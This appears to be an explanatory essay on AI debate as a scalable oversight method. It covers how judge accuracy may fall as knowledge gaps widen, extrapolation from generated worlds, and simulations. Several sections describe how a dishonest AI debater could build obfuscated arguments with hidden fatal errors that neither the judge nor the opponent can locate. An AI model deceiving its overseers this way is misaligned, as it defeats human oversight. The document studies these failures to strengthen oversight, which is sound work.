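An experiment with human judges might stop at a gap of ten facts, but an engineer who approves a coding agent's work could lack thousands of facts that the agent has. To apply an oversight curve to that engineer, a developer has to extrapolate in three ways: to wider gaps in the same family of worlds (the worlds that one generator can produce), to other families with different entities and rules, and to real tasks. Success in one doesn't imply success in the others, so a protocol might work at any size in worlds of mentors and guilds and still fail on a small collection of real emails.

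In a family of generated worlds, an experimenter can check the predicted accuracy for a gap of any size, but on real tasks this is possible only where somebody already knows the answer.

### Two curves that agree up to a gap of six

Suppose an experimenter tests a debate protocol on questions where the judge lacks 0, 2, 4 or 6 relevant facts, with 300 independent judgments at each gap. Two formulas describe the results about equally well:

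accuracy = 0.5 + 0.45e^(−g/10)

accuracy = 0.7 + 0.25e^(−g/5)

Under the first formula, debate slows the fall in the judge's accuracy, but accuracy still approaches chance. Under the second, accuracy levels off at 70% as the judge lacks more facts. The last column of the table shows roughly how many judgments an experimenter would need at each gap to have an 80% chance of rejecting the first formula if the second is true.

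| Gap (g) | First formula | Second formula | Judgments needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% | no number is enough |
| 2 | 86.8% | 86.8% | over a million |
| 4 | 80.2% | 81.2% | 11,000 |
| 6 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 1,800 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 73.4% | 360 |
| 20 | 56.1% | 70.5% | 90 |
| 40 | 50.8% | 70.0% | 50 |

The formulas' predicted accuracies differ by less than three percentage points at a gap of six, about one standard error with 300 judgments, but by 19 points at a gap of 40.

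Collecting more data at small gaps does little to help predict accuracy at large ones. If the first formula is true and the experimenter estimates its floor, ceiling and rate of decline from the original 1,200 judgments, the standard error of the floor is roughly 50 percentage points, so the data hardly constrain it. Ten times as many judgments at the same four gaps would reduce the standard error to about 17 points. Adding 300 judgments at a gap of 20 to the original data would reduce it to about six.

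### Predicting a larger world, then generating it

In a generated world, the experimenter can test the extrapolation. They can fit a curve to gaps up to six, write down its prediction for a gap of 12, then generate questions with that gap and measure the judge's accuracy. At a gap of 12, the first formula predicts 64% and the second 72%. The experimenter then adds the result to the data, refits the curve and predicts accuracy at 24, and later at 48. They have to record each prediction before measuring, because anyone who already knows the result can find a formula that fits it.

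A prediction one doubling beyond the largest measured gap deserves some trust if the prediction for each earlier doubling was wrong by about two points, but very little if the errors grew from two points to five and then eleven. Making each prediction with several formulas also helps, since the gap at which they start to disagree is the one to measure next.

The judge's own reasoning limits how large a gap can be measured. A judge can lack 40 relevant facts only if the question depends on at least 40. If the judge gets each step right 97% of the time, as in the earlier examples, it answers such a question correctly only 65% of the time even with every fact. Both formulas start at 95%, which would require the judge to be right about 99.7% of the time at each step. With weaker judges, accuracy would become too low to measure further declines while there were still facts left to hide.

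*PhantomEnvironments* reports successful transfer to a larger world, although it tested searching, not oversight. Kabra and colleagues trained small models in a world of 1,000 people. The models did as well in a new world of the same size at every chain length, and only slightly worse in a world of 10,000, a drop the researchers attribute to noisier search results.

The number of searches the models made was less predictable. Only the Qwen2.5 models kept searching more as the chain grew. Llama-3.2-3B's searches increased at first and then levelled off, and Phi-4-mini showed no such pattern. A line fitted to Llama's searches on short questions would have overestimated its searches on long ones. The results also don't apply directly to judge accuracy, because the models could look up every fact and never had to choose between rival arguments.

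### When partial evidence helps

An oversight curve may also bend because of how the question combines its facts. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a simplified debate about a world that consists of a list of features, such as the pixels of an image. Both debaters see every feature. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature, and the judge updates its estimate of the answer. A debater scores better the closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate. The model leaves out lies about features because the opponent could point one out and the judge could check that feature.

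If the answer depends on at most N features, an honest debater can reveal all of them without help, so the debate reaches the truth. With N + 1 features, the error can reach its maximum.

Accuracy can fall abruptly just past the measured range, as a parity question shows. Suppose a program assigns each person's guild by a separate coin flip, and the question is whether an odd number of nine particular people belong to the Salt guild. A judge who knows eight of the nine guilds still has to guess, because the answer depends on the ninth. If each debater can reveal eight guilds, the dishonest one can reveal only the guilds of people outside the question, so the judge never learns the ninth. Accuracy would be 100% for questions about one to eight people and 50% for questions about nine, so measurements on one to eight people would not predict the drop.

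The judge can do much better when the answer is a sum. Suppose the question is how much tax a district pays, and the largest village accounts for up to half of the possible variation, the next largest for a quarter, the next for an eighth, and so on. Once a debater has revealed what the four largest villages pay, the rest can change the total by at most a sixteenth of its range. Adding more small villages therefore enlarges the world but hardly affects the judge's accuracy. Kovařík and Carey prove a similar result for debates in which each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature. With weights like these, the error is at most a sixteenth of the range after 16 rounds and 1/256 after 64.

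These results depend on the weights. If every village pays a similar amount, one debater can reveal the high payments and the other the low ones, leaving the judge's estimate near the middle. The judge in this model doesn't account for debaters choosing what to reveal.

When the features are independent pieces of evidence, the judge can use the debate to estimate how much the unrevealed features could matter. If the debaters present their strongest arguments first, their remaining arguments can be no stronger than their latest ones. Suppose 30 features matter, the debaters have revealed 20, and the latest argument from each side shifted the judge's log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.1. The remaining ten can shift them by at most 1.0 in total, so a judge who is now 90% sure would end up between 77% and 96% sure after seeing all 30.

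In Kovařík and Carey's model, a debate is probably far from the truth if swapping the speaking order changes the debaters' scores a lot. An experimenter can measure this change at every gap without knowing the right answers. If the change grows as the gap widens, accuracy may fall at larger gaps.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a similar contrast for a single AI model that has to prove the result of a long computation involving many human judgments. If the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of those judgments were wrong, a person can check a few of them at random. In one of the paper's protocols, the number of checks depends on that fraction and hardly at all on the length of the computation. If the result depends on every judgment, the person has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks less fragile by rephrasing questions,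 or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

The protocol can also change the shape of the curve. Parity is hard in the simplified debate because the debaters can only reveal single features. With the splitting method described earlier for chains of mentors, each debater states whether the first half of the group contains an odd number of Salt members. Repeated splitting narrows the dispute to one person, whose guild the judge can check. Kovařík and Carey's simplified model doesn't include high-level claims like these, though they expect such claims to make debates more efficient.

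### Flaws that neither debater can find

Splitting works only if the honest debater can tell which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and changed the rules to fix several problems. In *Debate update* (2020), they reported that a dishonest debater could still often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no remedy for these obfuscated arguments, and thought the problem might seriously limit what debate can do.

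*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses factoring to illustrate the problem. Suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime. She divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The number is not prime, and a fast test can show this without finding a factor, so both debaters know that at least one of Alice's claims is false. But to find out which, her opponent Bob would have to factor the number, and no known method for ordinary computers can do that in a reasonable time. If he challenges a range at random, he will almost certainly pick one that Alice is right about.

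A world of mentors and guilds cannot produce this problem when both debaters have all the facts and the solver's derivation, because the honest debater always knows where the lie is. Judges might stay accurate at every size in such a world and still fail on problems that the debaters cannot fully solve. An experimenter could test for this with questions that only the program can answer. For example, the program could multiply two large primes and withhold them from the debaters. The stored primes would then show which of Alice's ranges contained a factor, but neither debater would know.

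*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could reach a different verdict from a complete examination of the argument. It therefore asks for a proof that the protocol gives nearly the same result as that examination. In an online comment, Barnes suggests that obfuscated arguments may often be hard to construct because they have to spread the chance of error over many separate claims, though this is easy to do with possible factors.

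In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the probability that each claim is false instead of having to pick out the false one. If there are 100 claims and he can't tell which one is wrong, he can give each a probability of 1%. Together these estimates imply one expected error, which casts doubt on Alice's conclusion. Alice can't show that any single estimate is wrong, because she doesn't know where the error is either.

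This method works for arguments that hold despite small errors in their parts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either picks one of Alice's claims to examine or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because two thirds of the published papers on the subject support it. If at most half actually do, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can check a random paper from those she counts as support, and he has at least a one in four chance of catching a false claim. If she had said that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake could overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him object to such an argument instead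 of checking every paper.

If each paper depends on further claims of the same kind, every level divides Bob's guaranteed chance of reaching a false claim by four. He can make up for this by repeating the debate. With 100 repetitions, the guarantee is as follows.

| Levels of argument | Guaranteed chance that Bob catches Alice at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 79% |
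| 4 | 32% |
| 5 | 9% |

If Bob did no better than the guarantee, an experiment that tested only one and two levels would find almost no decline. About 3,100 repetitions would restore a 95% chance at five levels, but the drop would then come a few levels deeper. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can avoid this kind of growth in work if it uses only people's verdicts and assumes nothing about how they reach them. Repetition still takes far less work than checking everything, since splitting each claim into 99 would produce about 9.5 billion claims after five levels.

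### Judges below a minimum ability

Irving and Askell proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that debate helps only judges above some minimum ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) stresses that only experiments with people can establish whether human judges meet that minimum.

Majority voting shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose an overseer holds 101 debates about the same question, each with a different judge, and accepts the majority verdict. If the judges err independently, the majority is right 98% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 16% of the time when each is right 45% of the time. A gradual fall in individual accuracy as the gap widened would therefore cause a sharp drop in the accuracy of the majority verdict.

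Gemma-3-4B's drop in accuracy in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is consistent with such a minimum, but the experiment does not show whether the minimum ability rises with the number of missing facts. If it does, people who benefit from debate at a gap of 10 could be misled by it at a gap of 100, even if the critic's advantage over the judge stayed the same.

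In their formula for ratings, Engels and colleagues assume that skill at an oversight game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once greater ability brings no further benefit. Models roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy. But to predict how well oversight would work against much stronger systems, the researchers extended the straight lines and assumed that no game levels off. For a system rated 400 points higher than its overseer in general ability, they estimated a 51.7% chance of successful oversight in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three games. A judge who picks a side at random in debate succeeds half the time, so the 51.7% is close to chance. The slopes also varied widely between games, so the slope measured in one game does not reliably predict the slope in another.

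### Other families and real tasks

An experimenter can test whether a result carries over to other families of worlds by building several generators and using the results from all but one to predict accuracy on the one left out. The families should differ in ways that could change how accuracy varies with the knowledge gap, such as how questions combine facts, whether a few entities have most of the links, and whether the debaters can find every error.

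Suppose six families reach 75% accuracy at gaps of 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 16 facts. If a seventh family comes from the same population, and the logarithms of these gaps follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for the gap at which it reaches 75% runs from about 2 facts to 32. More judgments within the six families would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between families. To narrow it, the experimenter would need more families or an explanation of why some are harder than others.

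Real tasks don't come from the same population as a set of generators, so even this wide interval may not cover them. But PhantomEnvironments shows that skills learned in an invented world can be useful outside it. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the fictional people raised its average score on six sets of search questions, most of them about real topics, from 25.5 to 48.4. The trained model still scored 46.5 when the articles for all six sets were merged into one much larger collection.

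But training can improve a model's skill without making its scores predictable. After the same training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 on one of the six sets and 35.4 on another, and no one could have predicted from its results in the fictional worlds which set it would do better on. Similarly, a protocol could help judges in both invented worlds and real tasks even if its oversight curve predicted their accuracy on real tasks badly.

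A direct test would use real material with known answers. An experimenter could take old software faults whose causes programmers have since confirmed, hide some of the relevant files from the judge, and let two models argue about the cause. Before the debates, the experimenter would use the curve from generated worlds to predict the judge's accuracy for each number of hidden files, and record the predictions. Accurate predictions for several kinds of material would be good evidence that the curve holds for gaps of those sizes. They would be weaker evidence about problems that nobody has solved, which are probably harder in other ways.

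The Google DeepMind paper describes this as the central difficulty in experiments on debate. Researchers have to design tasks and gaps that resemble the gap between people and future systems, and nobody knows what that gap will look like. According to the paper, some correct decisions may also have no short justification, such as when a model relies on statistical patterns in a very large dataset. Chains of mentors don't resemble such cases, because a debater can always list the facts that determine the answer. A generator could produce more similar cases by making an answer depend slightly on each of several thousand facts.

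### Simulating large problems instead of extrapolating to them

Synthetic scalable oversight, which replaces language with random graphs of claims, would let researchers simulate large problems directly. In the mathematical version, the only one its developers have built, links between theorems represent how much proving one would help to prove another. A few theorems are targets. Each agent has a private collection of theorems and access to a public one, but can see only a limited number at a time. An agent can try to prove a statement, propose a new one, or estimate whether a statement is true and which others would help to prove it. The program uses the graph to simulate the outcome, so agents don't write proofs.

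The agents then learn by trial and error under a system of rewards. Because the agents are small, dozens of training runs take minutes on a machine with eight graphics processors. This let the developers search automatically through about 4,000 reward systems. Agents solved targets faster under the best one than under the shared rewards, bounties or prediction market that the developers had designed by hand.

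In the proposed debate version, the graph would describe how the judge thinks claims relate to one another, such as one claim making another more likely. Two agents would take turns adding claims to the debate, and the judge would work out the probability of the disputed statement from those claims alone. The correct answer would be what the judge would conclude after seeing every claim in the graph. A researcher could enlarge the graph from 100 claims to a million while keeping the number of claims in the debate fixed, and see whether the judge's verdict moved away from the correct answer. A more elaborate version would also use a computer search to look for better rules of debate.

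The developers' condition for trusting such results is that a simulated debate ranks protocols in the same order as natural-language experiments do, on questions with known answers. This is their most important next milestone. They regard connecting their trained mathematical agents to real language models as the ultimate test of a simulation's accuracy, but they have not yet tried it.

Matching the order of the protocols is a fairly weak test if researchers compare only a few. Three protocols have six possible orders, so a simulation unrelated to reality would get the order right one time in six. An order that is correct on small problems could also reverse on large ones. If the two earlier formulas described two different protocols, the first would be very slightly better at gaps of one and two, and clearly worse from six onwards. A stronger test would adjust the simulation to match small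 debates in natural language, predict the order of many protocols in larger debates, and then hold those debates.

Even a simulation that passed this test would depend on its assumptions about what large problems look like. The developers' mathematical graphs use a method in which new theorems tend to link to theorems that already have many links. They point out that a result proved for one kind of random graph might fail for another. In a network of 100 claims with four links each on average, the best-connected claim has about 20 links under this method and about 10 if links form completely at random. With 10,000 claims, the figures are about 200 and 14. A researcher who had seen only small networks could easily choose the wrong method, and the error would grow with the size of the simulation.

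Real data can help with this choice, but it is incomplete. The developers note that a library of formal mathematics usually keeps only one proof of each result and leaves out useless theorems. In a simulation without useless theorems, rewarding agents for proving anything at all would look sensible. The developers also suggest asking language models to list many statements about a problem and how these relate. Another of their suggestions is to compare the ideas that stronger and weaker models raise and extend the trend, although this is also an extrapolation.

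The proposed debate simulation also leaves out two of the reasons a curve might bend. In its simplest version, the debaters see every possible argument, so they can't make a mistake that neither can find. The judge combines claims by the rules of probability, so it can't fall below the minimum ability needed to follow a debate. The developers suggest limiting what the debaters know in later versions. A realistic judge would need to make errors of its own, at rates measured in people or language models.

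Synthetic scalable oversight therefore still requires extrapolation, which now depends on the choice of graphs and agents. This is an improvement because the assumptions are explicit and researchers can easily vary them. If one protocol performs best on several very different kinds of graph, its success is less likely to depend on any one of them. Researchers will know to measure the number of links in real arguments if the best protocol changes with that number.

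Generated worlds in natural language could help test the simulations. Researchers could copy the facts and saved derivations of the 40-person world into a graph, then run the same protocols with tiny agents on the graph and with language models reading the text, at several sizes. If the protocols ranked differently in the two versions, a badly chosen distribution of graphs could not be the cause, since both versions would have the same underlying structure. Researchers would have to look for the cause in the simulated debaters, the judge, or the way the simulation represents arguments.
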